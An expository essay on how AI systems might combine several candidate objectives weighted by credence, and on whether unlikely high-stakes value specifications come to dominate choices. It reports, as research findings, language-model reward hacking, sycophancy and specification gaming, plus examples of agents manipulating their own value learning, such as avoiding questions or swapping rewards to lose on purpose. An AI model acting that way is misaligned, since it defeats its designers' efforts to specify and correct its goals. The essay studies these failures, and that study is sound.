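# Combining Uncertain Value Specifications in AI Objectives, and Whether Unlikely High-Stakes Ones Take Control

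## Why an AI might be given several candidate objectives

An AI system that acts on its own needs a standard for telling better results from worse ones. Its designers usually supply that standard as an objective, a mathematical function that the system tries to maximise. Some researchers propose supplying several candidate objectives instead, each with a probability of being the right one, and having the system maximise the probability-weighted total. The proposal draws on a branch of moral philosophy that asks how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true. As in that field, a candidate that is very unlikely to be right may determine the choice if the values it assigns to outcomes are large enough.

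### Objectives, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, software learns from numerical feedback on its own actions. The objective is a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might get one point for each gram of dust it collects. A utility function scores a whole outcome or a whole history of events. The difference rarely matters for the problems that follow. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on teaching human values to machines, treats the two as interchangeable as long as either may depend on history, and allows designers to write the function by hand or have the system learn it from data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also includes preferences and costs, which other fields use to describe how good one action or state is relative to another.

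A policy is the rule an agent follows to choose what to do in each situation. Training searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. A single hand-written objective is risky because anything the reward function leaves out has no effect on that search. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, point out that a robot vacuum can clean a room in many unacceptable ways, for example by breaking a vase or harming a cat. A reward for collecting dust penalizes neither. The designer can add penalties for both, but has to think of each case beforehand. Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, makes the same point about a superintelligent machine, which would act as programmed even where the formal specification poorly matches what people intended. He imagines such a machine with the task of finding a process that eliminates cancerous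 cells from a human body, and cremation would satisfy that wording.

Current systems show the gap on a small scale. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of simple test environments, into text and records both the reward the model observes and a hidden score that tracks what the designers wanted. In several environments, frontier models with no training on the tasks earned high observed reward but failed on the hidden score. They did well on the hidden score in an environment that tests whether an agent lets people interrupt it, but only because they had misunderstood the environment. Reinforcement learning on models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters did not fix the problem, because the models settled on a locally rewarding strategy before they found the safe one. The results from these toy environments have not yet been shown to carry over directly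 to coding agents.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) sorts such failures by when they happen. Reward hacking happens during training, when a model learns to exploit a badly specified reward. Deployment-time specification gaming happens when a model exploits flaws in the description of its task. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is a well-documented case.

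### Value specifications and credences

A pool of candidates means that the system no longer depends on one of them being right. Each candidate is a value specification: one account of what the AI should value, written as a function that scores options or outcomes. A reward function can serve as one, and so can a moral theory. The credence of a value specification is the probability that it is the right one, and the credences in a pool sum to 1. (A pool does nothing about a flaw that all its members share. Ten reward functions that omit the cat protect it no better than one.)

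*Superintelligence 21*, an online discussion of value learning, compares a system in this position to someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what she needs. Suppose the friend has just lost her job. The helper assigns a credence of 0.7 to her wanting help with job applications and 0.3 to her wanting an evening off from thinking about them. If the first guess is right, an evening of applications scores 6 and an evening at the cinema scores 4. If the second is right, applications score 0 and the cinema scores 8. The stakes of a specification are the difference between the scores it gives to the options being compared, so they are 2 for the first guess and 8 for the second. The helper is more confident in the first guess but would do more damage by ignoring the second, so a sensible choice has to take account of both.

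### Two kinds of uncertainty

In the friend's case there is a right answer, and she can give it. This kind of uncertainty, about what a system's designers or users meant, is called reward uncertainty. For example, the owner of the vacuum cleaner did not want the vase broken and would say so if asked. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) formalizes the idea. It pairs each candidate utility function with the statement that this function is the correct one, and the agent updates the probability of that statement on the feedback it receives, much as it would update any other factual belief. "Correct" has a modest meaning here, since a moral fact is just a fact that the programmers have told the agent to treat as relevant to its values. Feedback may still not settle which function is correct, because a designer who never imagined some situation may have had no intention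 about it.

Moral uncertainty is different because it can remain even when all the ordinary facts are known. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20. She can spend it on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows all of this, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, and she cannot find out by studying malaria further. Fundamental moral truths, if there are any, are necessarily true, so nobody can compile a track record of how often confident moral judgements turn out to be right, as one can for weather forecasts.

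Different objectives may also be hard to measure in the same units. In the friend's case, both guesses can be scored on one scale because they concern how well one person's evening goes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a harder case, in which someone can save five innocent people by killing one. She gives equal credence to classical utilitarianism, which counts welfare, and to a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. To weigh the two, she must know whether four extra deaths are worse on the first theory than the killing is on the second. At least one of the theories is false, and it is hard to say what could determine how to convert between their units. Some theories do not assign quantities at all. Kantian ethics sorts actions into those that satisfy the Categorical Imperative and those that violate it, and has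 no place for the claim that murder is ten times as wrong as lying.

Philosophers call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its choiceworthiness. *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté, 2023) offers proofs that an option's expected choiceworthiness across moral theories is undefined, on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. If that is right, a better choice of unit would not be enough to make the calculation possible.

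### How the idea reached AI

Seventeenth-century theologians already disagreed about how to act under moral uncertainty. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while their Jesuit opponents allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The modern debate began in earnest with Ted Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* in 2000. Lockhart, and Jacob Ross in 2006, defended versions of the view that a morally uncertain person should weight how much is at stake under each theory by that theory's probability. MacAskill and colleagues also make this their default, at least where the theories allow comparison.

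Some philosophers think that a person's moral doubts have no bearing on what she ought to do. On this view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels externalism, what she ought to do depends only on the true moral principles and her beliefs about ordinary facts. MacAskill and colleagues argue against this with the example of Jane, who is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy equally. She leans towards the view that animal welfare has no moral value but also finds the opposite view plausible. The risotto is better on one view and worse on neither, so it seems clear that she would be making some kind of mistake by ordering the foie gras. Externalism also gives a designer no guidance on what to program while the true principles remain in dispute.

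In *Learning what to value*, Dewey (2011) proposed an AI agent with a pool of possible utility functions, each with a probability that changes with the agent's experience. He was mainly concerned with the first kind of uncertainty. The second kind entered AI through machine ethics, where researchers had mostly tried to implement one ethical theory at a time. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) cite Bogosian (2017) among the efforts to apply the philosophers' framework to machine ethics. Bogosian argued that designers should make machines that are themselves uncertain about morality, because moral philosophers disagree so widely.

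### Where the credences come from

Ecoffet and Lehman mention two sources, the beliefs of the system's designer and a survey of its stakeholders. The designer's beliefs are easier to obtain but probably less reliable. MacAskill and colleagues review psychological experiments in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time, and those who put their chance of error at one in a thousand were wrong 19% of the time. The experiments covered checkable questions, but there is little reason to expect people to do better in ethics. A designer who is as overconfident as the people in the first group, and who leaves a probability of 0.02 for everything outside a favourite theory, should have left about fifteen times as much.

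Surveys draw on many people's judgement instead of one person's. *Computer Says I Don't Know* (2021) uses a statistical model of people's choices to sort the moral views in a society into a few classes with distinct preferences, and the size of each class can serve as a credence. A credence of 1% would then mean that 1% of people hold a theory, not that the theory has a 1% chance of being true. If that theory prevails, the majority can complain that a handful of people outvoted them, whereas letting it prevail might be a sensible precaution if 1% were the probability that it is true.

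Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, also worry that people answer surveys about simplified scenarios, while the machine has to act in a particular situation. They imagine a firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country. One room holds scarce insulin and the other an unconscious patient. With little time and a small processor, the robot predicts that the blockade will last and saves the insulin, although a fuller analysis would have shown that the blockade was likely to end soon. They argue that the robot should trust a theory less when applying it requires calculations the robot can't do well, so they let the credence in a theory vary from one action to another. Under many ways of combining the theories' scores, an option that every theory ranks higher can then come out lower overall. Szabo and Modgil regard this as a relative of Simpson's paradox and not necessarily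 a fault.

The last source of candidate objectives is human behaviour, from which inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain what people do. The same behaviour often fits more than one reward function, so observation may leave several candidates. For example, someone who walks past a charity collector may be indifferent, short of money or late for a train.

A system that learns its values while acting may also interfere with that learning. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that assigns equal credence to valuing cakes and valuing deaths, and can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. Before acting, it can ask which value is right, and it will adopt whatever answer it gets. Suppose it judges its future acts by its present, evenly divided values. Asking is equally likely to lead to one cake, worth 0.5, or three deaths, worth 1.5, for an average of 1.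 Causing the three deaths without asking is worth 1.5, so the agent does not ask. Armstrong's eventual remedy is to require that no action available to the agent can change the credence it expects to end up with, whatever other facts it takes as given.

### Scores without a fixed size

Credences always lie between 0 and 1, but the scores a specification gives to options have no such limits. Multiplying all of a specification's scores by a positive number and adding a constant is called a positive affine transformation, and it leaves that specification's own preferences unchanged. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit is a transformation of this kind, since it multiplies by 1.8 and adds 32. Readings of 10, 20 and 30 degrees become 50, 68 and 86, which are in the same order and still equally spaced. Similarly, a theory that scores two options at −1 and −2 could score them at −1,000 and −2,000 and,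 taken alone, would still pick the same option. But once somebody adds its scores to those of another theory, the factor of 1,000 can change which option has the highest total.

Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that reaches a smoke-filled hallway about five minutes before the human crew and has time to attend to only one of two rooms. Through the open door on the right, it can see a collapsed person who will die unless it controls the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are still inside. The robot can break that door down just in time for the crew to reach them. It has been given two moral theories, which disagree about what it should do. Its version of utilitarianism favours the left room because the expected number of lives at stake there is two, compared with one on the right. Its version of deontology, an ethics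 of duties, favours the right room because it treats rescuing a person in plain and immediate danger as close to an absolute obligation.

| Value specification | Credence | Left room | Right room | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 | 9,000 |

Utilitarianism gets most of the credence because nearly all of the robot's stakeholders favour it, but the stakes are much higher under the less favoured alternative. Can a specification with a credence of 0.01 decide which door the robot goes through?

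## How the credence-weighted sum works

The simplest way to act on a pool of value specifications is to multiply each specification's score for an option by its credence, add the results, and choose the option with the highest total. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. In symbols, the system chooses the option $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i p_i V_i(a)$$

Here $V_i(a)$ is the score that specification $i$ gives to option $a$, $p_i$ is the credence in that specification, and the summation sign means adding over all the specifications in the pool.

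For the firefighting robot, the left room's total is 0.99 × (−1) + 0.01 × (−10,000) = −100.99, and the right room's is 0.99 × (−2) + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −11.98. The right room has the higher total, so the robot goes through the open door, which is the option deontology favors, even though deontology has a credence of only 0.01.

### An uncertain agent and an averaged objective

As long as the credences stay fixed, an agent that follows this rule makes the same choices as an agent with no uncertainty at all. This is easiest to see when rewards are linear, as they are in Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. A robot there crosses a grid of different terrains. A list of features $\phi(\xi)$ describes each path $\xi$, for example by counting the grass cells and lava cells on it. A reward function is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the reward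 for a path is the sum of the features times their weights, written $w \cdot \phi(\xi)$. If the robot has several candidate lists $w_i$ with credences $p_i$, then

$$\sum_i p_i \,(w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)) = \Big(\sum_i p_i w_i\Big) \cdot \phi(\xi) = \bar{w} \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

A path's features are the same whichever candidate is right, so they factor out of the sum and leave a single list of averaged weights, $\bar{w}$.

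Suppose two candidates have equal credence and both assign a reward of −1 to each grass cell, but one assigns 0 to each lava cell and the other assigns −10. A path over three grass cells and one lava cell scores −3 on the first candidate and −13 on the second, for an average of −8. A robot that was certain the lava reward was −5 would also score this path at −8, and its score for every other path would match the average too.

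For any scoring functions, the weighted total $\sum_i p_i V_i(a)$ is itself a scoring function, and following the rule means maximising it. This is true whether or not the rewards are linear, though linear rewards make the averaged objective easy to write down. It also holds when the agent is uncertain what an action will lead to, because averaging over outcomes first or specifications first gives the same number.

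Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the reward function a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wanted, and infer which other reward functions would fit that evidence. If the designer tested the robot only on maps without lava, every possible weight on lava fits equally well. If the candidate weights lie evenly on either side of zero, their mean is zero, and a robot that maximises expected reward will drive over lava as if it were harmless. They note in their appendix that maximising expected reward ignores the uncertainty they had worked so hard to obtain. They used worst-case planning instead, which chooses the plan whose lowest score across the candidates is highest. A lava weight that might be +10 or −10 has a mean of zero but a worst value of −10, so the spread can affect which plan the robot chooses.

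### Dividing a resource

The weighted sum is also known for giving everything to one specification. Suppose an AI has to divide 100 units of a resource between two projects. Specification A has a credence of 0.6 and values only the first project, at 1 per unit. Specification B has a credence of 0.4 and values only the second, at 2 per unit. Each unit spent on the first project adds 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to the sum, and each unit spent on the second adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. These amounts are the same for every unit, so the second project gets all 100, for a total of 80, compared with 70 for an even split.

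A small change in credence can reverse the result. If A's credence were 0.66, a unit for B would count for slightly more than a unit for A (0.68 against 0.66), and B's project would get everything. If A's credence were 0.67, a unit for B would count for slightly less (0.66 against 0.67), and B's project would get nothing.

Now suppose that value grows with the square root of the units, so that $x$ units are worth $\sqrt{x}$ to A or $2\sqrt{x}$ to B. The first few units on a project then do more good than the last few. If A's project gets $x$ units, the sum is

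$$0.6\sqrt{x} + 0.8\sqrt{100 - x}$$

This sum is highest when one more unit would add the same amount to it on either project, so $0.6/\sqrt{x} = 0.8/\sqrt{100-x}$, which gives $x = 36$. A's project gets 36 units and B's gets 64, for a total of 3.6 + 6.4 = 10. If B's project got all 100 units, the total would be 8. Raising A's credence from 0.66 to 0.67 now only raises its share from about 49 units to about 51.

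Both versions use the same rule and credences, so the all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that value is linear in resources. With diminishing returns, the split still depends on the size of B's scores. If those scores were ten times larger, A's project would get less than one unit even with the square roots. Diminishing returns also don't help the firefighting robot, because it cannot be in two rooms at once. Tossing a coin would give it an expected total halfway between the totals for the two rooms, which can never be higher than the better one.

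### Credences that change with experience

Dewey's agent, whose credences change with experience, follows a version of the same rule. In slightly simplified notation, an agent with a past history $e$ chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_h P(h \mid e, a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

A complete history $h$ is the sequence of the agent's actions and observations from its first step to its last. $P(h \mid e, a)$ is the probability of that history, given the past $e$ and the action $a$ under consideration. $U$ is one utility function from the pool, $U(h)$ is the score it gives the history, and $P(U \mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right one, given everything that happens in $h$. The inner sum averages over utility functions, and the outer sum averages over possible futures. *Value learners and wireheading*, an online discussion of the rule, explains that for each possible future,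 the agent weights the utility functions by the probabilities they would have if that future came to pass.

The helper whose friend has lost her job can expect a better result by asking before choosing. With credences of 0.7 and 0.3, an evening of job applications scores 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2, and the cinema scores 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.2, so a helper who has to choose now should pick the cinema. A helper who can ask first has a 0.7 chance of learning that applications are better, for a score of 6, and a 0.3 chance of learning that the cinema is, for a score of 8. The expected score is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6, which is 1.4 more than choosing now. A helper who was certain of the averaged scores would gain nothing by asking, so the weighted sum is no longer equivalent to an averaged objective when the agent can learn more before it acts.

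The inner probabilities need to depend on the future history, not on the agent's present state of mind. Armstrong's agent, which could bake one cake or cause three deaths, used its present credences and so did not ask which was right. If the credences follow the answer, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, against 1.5 for causing the deaths unasked, so the agent asks. But the agent can still have a reason to stay ignorant. If it has worked out that the answer will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, while not asking leaves its credences evenly divided and is still worth 1.5.

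In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), Armstrong, Leike and colleagues trace such failures to learning processes that the agent can influence through its own actions. They describe a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. The child can succeed more easily as a banker, with a reward of 10 compared with 1 as a doctor. If the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child can choose its own reward function by choosing whom to ask. If both parents would give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact that the child cannot influence.

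An agent can still manipulate what it learns to value even if its actions leave the average credence unchanged. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its own side loses. White's victory is the goal half the time either way, but the agent will make the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Dewey's formula puts no restriction on $P(U \mid h)$, so it allows all of these learning processes, and the designer has to rule out the bad ones.

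### Why add the scores at all?

The formulas describe what an agent would do, but not why anyone should want it to. The most developed defence of the sum is MacAskill and Ord's *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), which defends it only for theories that give quantitative scores on a common scale. The paper begins with two simpler rules that depend on credences but not stakes.

The first alternative to the weighted sum is to follow the theory with the highest credence, but the result then depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism, which requires her to kill one person to save ten, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids it. Under this rule, she should kill. She then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gives each a credence of 0.3. The theory that forbids killing now has the highest credence, so she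 should not kill, even though her credence that killing is right is still 0.6. The weighted sum avoids this reversal because two versions with the same scores as the original theory, and half its credence each, together contribute as much as it did.

A natural repair is to choose the option that is most likely to be right, whichever theories support it. But someone who does this can go round in a circle and end up worse off. Ursula divides her credence almost equally among three theories:

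| Option | Theory 1 (0.33) | Theory 2 (0.33) | Theory 3 (0.34) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3.00 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2.68 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.32 |
| A-minus | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.00 |

She starts with A and can switch to B, which two of the three theories prefer. She can then switch to C, which two prefer to B, and then to A-minus, which two prefer to C. After three switches, each of which was probably right, she has an option that every theory scores one point below A. If she had followed the weighted sum, she would have kept A.

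Stakes matter even more in the case of Susan, a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients, a human named Anne and a chimpanzee named Charlotte. Susan gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and the view that it doesn't count at all. If she gives Anne the whole dose, Anne will survive with a welfare of 50. If she gives it all to Charlotte, Charlotte will recover completely, with a welfare of 100. If she splits it, each will have 49. When only humans count, the three options score 50, 0 and 49. When both patients count, they score 50, 100 and 98. The weighted sums are 50 for Anne, 50 for Charlotte and 73.5 for splitting the dose.

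Splitting the dose is slightly wrong according to both theories, but each of the other options might be a very serious mistake. Splitting is the sensible choice, but Susan could never reach it by picking one theory and obeying it.

### The analogy with ordinary uncertainty, and its limits

Susan's case shows that stakes should matter, but not that she should multiply them by her credences and add. MacAskill and Ord argue for that method by analogy with uncertainty about ordinary facts, where the standard approach is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. People do this whether they are unsure about biology, history or the weather, and it would be odd if moral questions alone needed a different method. Suppose someone is certain that it's wrong to eat a person but is unsure whether a chicken is one. She may not know whether her doubt is about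 what chickens can experience or about what it takes to be a person. If moral and factual uncertainty needed different rules, she might have to settle that question before she could decide whether to eat chicken.

The analogy doesn't seem to fail just because moral truths may be necessary. If they are, a theory has no real chance of being true in the way that there is a chance of rain, but MacAskill and Ord reply that the same goes for mathematics. The thousandth digit of π either is a 7 or isn't, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should pay up to one dollar for a bet that returns ten if it is.

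The philosopher Brian Weatherson raised a different objection, based on choices that affect only the chooser. Bob could stop at an art gallery on his way home. He won't enjoy it, but he thinks there is a small chance that seeing beautiful things would be good for him anyway. Weatherson thinks Bob makes no mistake by going straight home, even if the visit would have no downside. MacAskill and Ord doubt that a visit could have no downside, since Bob could do something more enjoyable with the time. If he instead had two equally long routes home, one of them past fine architecture, they think he should clearly take that one. They also offer two cases of their own. Charlie firmly believes that only pleasure makes a life go well, but he gives some credence to the view that achievement and friendship are good in themselves. A machine could give him a slightly more pleasant life without either, and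 plugging in seems too risky. Rebecca is evenly divided between valuing pleasure and valuing self-realization. A life with very nearly the most of both seems a better choice for her than one with the most of either and little of the other. Even readers who still think Bob may go straight home can find these cases persuasive, because much more is at stake in them.

MacAskill and Ord claim only that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way as factual uncertainty, whatever the right treatment is. If the right theory of factual uncertainty gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as some philosophers believe, then so does the right theory of moral uncertainty. And if someone already refuses to let tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide ordinary gambles, the analogy gives them no reason to let such probabilities decide moral ones.

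Expected value is a sensible guide partly because good and bad luck tend to even out over many separate gambles. Errors from a false moral theory don't even out, because the theory is false every time. If the firefighting robot's version of deontology is wrong, the robot will make the same mistake in every burning building.

### Harsanyi's theorem

When credences come from a survey, the analogy has little to offer, because a share of the population is not a probability of being right. A result from economics fits that case better. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considered how the preferences of a group should relate to those of its members. His theorem needs three assumptions:

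- Each member's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility theory, so that a member ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of the scores of their outcomes.
- The group's preferences satisfy the same axioms.
- If every member ranks one option at least as high as another, so does the group. Economists call this a Pareto condition.

The group's scores are therefore a weighted sum of the members' scores, plus a constant. The Pareto condition requires that two options with the same scores from every member get the same score from the group, so the group's score can depend only on the members' scores. The axioms also imply that a fifty-fifty gamble between two options scores halfway between them, both for each member and for the group. A weighted sum plus a constant is the only function of the members' scores for which this always holds.

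*An axiomatic approach to axiological uncertainty* (Riedener, 2020) makes the same kind of argument about moral theories instead of people. If each theory satisfies the axioms, and the overall ranking satisfies them along with a Pareto condition, then the overall ranking must take the form of an expected value across theories. This supports the sum more directly than the analogy does, because anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which assumption is false. Some people can, because an absolute prohibition on killing violates one of the axioms. Under such a prohibition, no probability of a killing, however small, is acceptable for the sake of a lesser good.

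The theorem also doesn't fix the weights. *Harsanyi's simple proof of utilitarianism*, an online introduction, notes that the original version allows some people's votes to count for more than others'. For the firefighting robot's two theories, weights of 0.99 and 0.01 satisfy all three assumptions, and so do weights of 0.99 and 0.00001, but the first pair sends the robot to the room on the right and the second sends it to the room on the left. The proof establishes that there should be a sum, but designers still need a common scale to determine what should go into it.

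Economists disagree about how much the theorem shows even when it is applied to people. *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2016) reports that Amartya Sen thought the theorem hardly relevant to social ethics. Its scores represent preferences between gambles, and showing that they also measure how well off people are requires a further argument.

### Principals with different beliefs

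Harsanyi's setting assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities, but an AI system's principals (the people it serves) often don't. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) uses the example of a robot that has to divide a cake between Alice and Bob to show what can go wrong. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

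If the robot always cuts the cake in half, Alice and Bob each get 20. Suppose instead that it gives the whole cake to Alice if the cake is red and to Bob if it's green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob, so both prefer this bet. But a robot with fixed weights will never carry it out. If Alice's weight is $r$ and Bob's is $1 - r$, giving her the cake scores $30r$, giving it to him scores $30(1-r)$, and cutting it scores 20. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives it to Alice if $r$ is above two thirds, gives it to Bob if $r$ is below one third, and otherwise cuts it.

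Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, work out what the robot should do instead. They look for Pareto optimal policies, where no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another, as judged by each principal's own beliefs before the robot starts. They prove that such a policy must evaluate each principal's interests using that principal's beliefs, and multiply each principal's starting weight by the probability that the principal gave to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with 0.5 each and the cake is red, her weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and his becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of nine to one, so Alice gets the cake. If the principals have the same beliefs, their weights change by the same factor, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed sum.

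The proof uses a hidden coin that determines which principal has the right account of both the world and its values. The shifting weights are the robot's changing beliefs about that coin, so the rule has the same form as Dewey's. The two rules differ in what counts as evidence. Here, Alice gains influence over the robot's goals by being right about the colour of a cake, even though that has no bearing on whether her goals are better than Bob's.

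Desai and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated frozen lake with two goals. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that its moves always succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that one move in five slips. In a world without slipping, the agent set off towards goal 2 but turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. The second principal's beliefs gave that run a probability of only about 0.17. In a slippery world, the same agent slipped on its first move. Because the first principal had considered this impossible, their weight fell to zero permanently.

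Both principals could accept the arrangement at the start because each expected to win the bet. The researchers also estimated how much reward the losing principal would still expect during the run. For the second principal, this stayed high until the agent turned towards goal 1, then dropped sharply. A principal in that position may be tempted to stop cooperating.

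## When an unlikely specification decides the outcome

A specification with low credence decides the outcome when its stakes are large enough to make up for the credence, and a short calculation gives the size they need to be. Take two options, and suppose that one specification with credence $p$ prefers option A while all the others prefer option B. Let $S$ be the stakes of the one specification and $s$ the average stakes of the others, weighted by their credences. Option A gains $pS$ over B from the one specification and loses $(1-p)s$ from the rest, so it has the higher total when

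$$pS > (1-p)s, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{S}{s} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

| Credence in the lone specification | How many times larger its stakes must be |
|---|---|
| 50% | more than 1 |
| 10% | more than 9 |
| 1% | more than 99 |
| 0.1% | more than 999 |
| One in a million | more than 999,999 |

At a credence of 1%, deontology decides the firefighting robot's choice if its stakes are more than 99 times those of utilitarianism, and they are 9,000 times as large. Weighted by credence, deontology favours the right room by 0.01 × 9,000 = 90, while utilitarianism favours the left by 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. The difference, 89.01, is the gap between the two totals of −11.98 and −100.99. Deontology stops deciding the outcome when its credence $p$ falls to the point where $9{,}000p = 1 - p$, which is 1/9,001, or about 0.011%. The robot would therefore still go through the open door if its stakeholders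 were 90 times less inclined towards deontology.

Only the differences between a theory's scores matter here. If deontology scored the left room at −1,000,000 and the right room at −999,999, its stakes would be 1 and the robot would go left. The scores don't have to be negative. *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) gives an example in which a moderate theory scores two options at 10 and 5, and a fanatical theory with a credence of only 0.00001 scores them at 5 and 1,000,000. The credence-weighted totals are about 10 and 15, so the option favoured by the fanatical theory wins. That theory's stakes are about 200,000 times those of the moderate theory, and about 100,000 times would have been enough.

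### More than two specifications

With a larger pool, each specification contributes its credence times the difference between its scores for the two options, with a plus sign if it prefers A and a minus sign if it prefers B. Option A wins if the sum is positive:

$$\sum_i p_i \big(V_i(A) - V_i(B)\big) > 0$$

The effects of unlikely specifications that favor the same action add up. Ten such theories, each with a credence of 0.001 and stakes of 9,000, would have the same effect on the robot as its one version of deontology.

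Unlikely specifications on opposite sides can cancel. Suppose the robot has a credence of 0.98 in utilitarianism, 0.01 in deontology and 0.01 in a third theory, which favors the left room with stakes of 9,000. Deontology and the third theory each contribute 90 in opposite directions, so utilitarianism's 0.98 decides the outcome. But they have to cancel almost exactly, with the third theory's stakes within 98 of deontology's. If the third theory's stakes were 8,900, it would contribute only 89, and the right room would win by 0.02. If they were 20,000, the robot would go left even if utilitarianism favored the right.

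### A definition of fanaticism

Szabo and colleagues wanted to define precisely when a method of combining theories is fanatical, since earlier writers had used the term informally. They start by defining a dominant subset. To test whether some of the theories in a pool form one, they discard the rest and scale up the remaining credences so that they sum to 1. The subset is dominant if it ranks the actions exactly as the full pool does and the discarded theories on their own would rank them differently. Deontology is a dominant subset of the robot's pool, because the full pool and deontology alone both put the right room first, while utilitarianism alone puts the left room first.

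A method is $k$-fanatical, for $k$ between 0 and 0.5, if for any pool of theories and any set of actions, one can add new theories that have a total credence of at most $k$ and form a dominant subset. Szabo and colleagues let the reader decide what counts as a low credence, but a method that only becomes fanatical at 0.4 is better than one that is fanatical at 0.3. A method is Pascalian if it is $k$-fanatical for every $k$ in this range, however small.

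They prove that the credence-weighted sum is Pascalian by constructing a theory that takes over. They list the actions in any order that doesn't end with the current winner. The new theory has credence $c$ and gives the action in position $i$ a score of $i \times m / c$, for some number $m$. The rule multiplies this score by the credence, so $c$ cancels and the theory adds $i \times m$ to the action's total, however small $c$ is. Each action therefore gets $m$ more from the new theory than the one before it. If $m$ is larger than any difference between the totals from the existing theories, the combined ranking is the same as the new theory's.

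Suppose the robot starts with utilitarianism alone, and then we add a theory that ranks the right room higher and has a credence of one in a thousand. With $m = 5$, the new theory's scores are 5,000 for the left room and 10,000 for the right. Weighted by credence, these add 5 and 10 to the rooms' totals. Utilitarianism contributes about −1 and −2, so the right room wins by about 8 to 4. With a credence of one in a million, scores of 5 million and 10 million would give about the same totals.

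The theorem establishes that the weighted sum has no built-in protection. It doesn't establish that any theory people believe has scores like these, because the proof tailors the new theory to the pool and the options. Szabo and colleagues do mention some real candidates. International law prohibits torture whatever the consequences, even if a state could prevent an existential catastrophe by no other means. Utilitarian reasoning can also produce extreme scores, as in longtermism, the view that many present choices matter enormously because of their effects on people in the far future. (Worst-case planning turns out to be Pascalian as well, whereas choosing the option with the highest median score is not fanatical at any $k$.)

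The definition requires that new theories can take over any pool, because a theory with little credence sometimes decides a case for an unobjectionable reason. Szabo and colleagues replace the robot's deontology with a milder version that scores the left room at −2 and the right room at −1, the mirror image of utilitarianism's scores. With equal credences, the two theories tie. A third theory with a credence of 0.01 scores the left room at −1 and the right room at 0, so the robot goes right. The third theory counts as a dominant subset, but it would be strange to object, since its stakes are no larger than those of the other theories and the robot needed some way to choose. It also stops deciding the outcome once the other two are no longer closely matched. If utilitarianism had a credence of 0.51 and the milder deontology 0.48, the left room would win by 0.51 to 0.49, whereas the original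 deontology prevails even against a credence of 0.99.

### When the problem doesn't arise

Large stakes do no harm when the specifications agree. If there were three collapsed people in the room on the right and nobody in the room on the left, both of the robot's theories would presumably favour going right, and it wouldn't matter which had the larger numbers. A theory that is extreme on some subjects may also have nothing at stake in most decisions; an absolute prohibition on killing, for example, has no bearing on which corridor a robot should sweep first.

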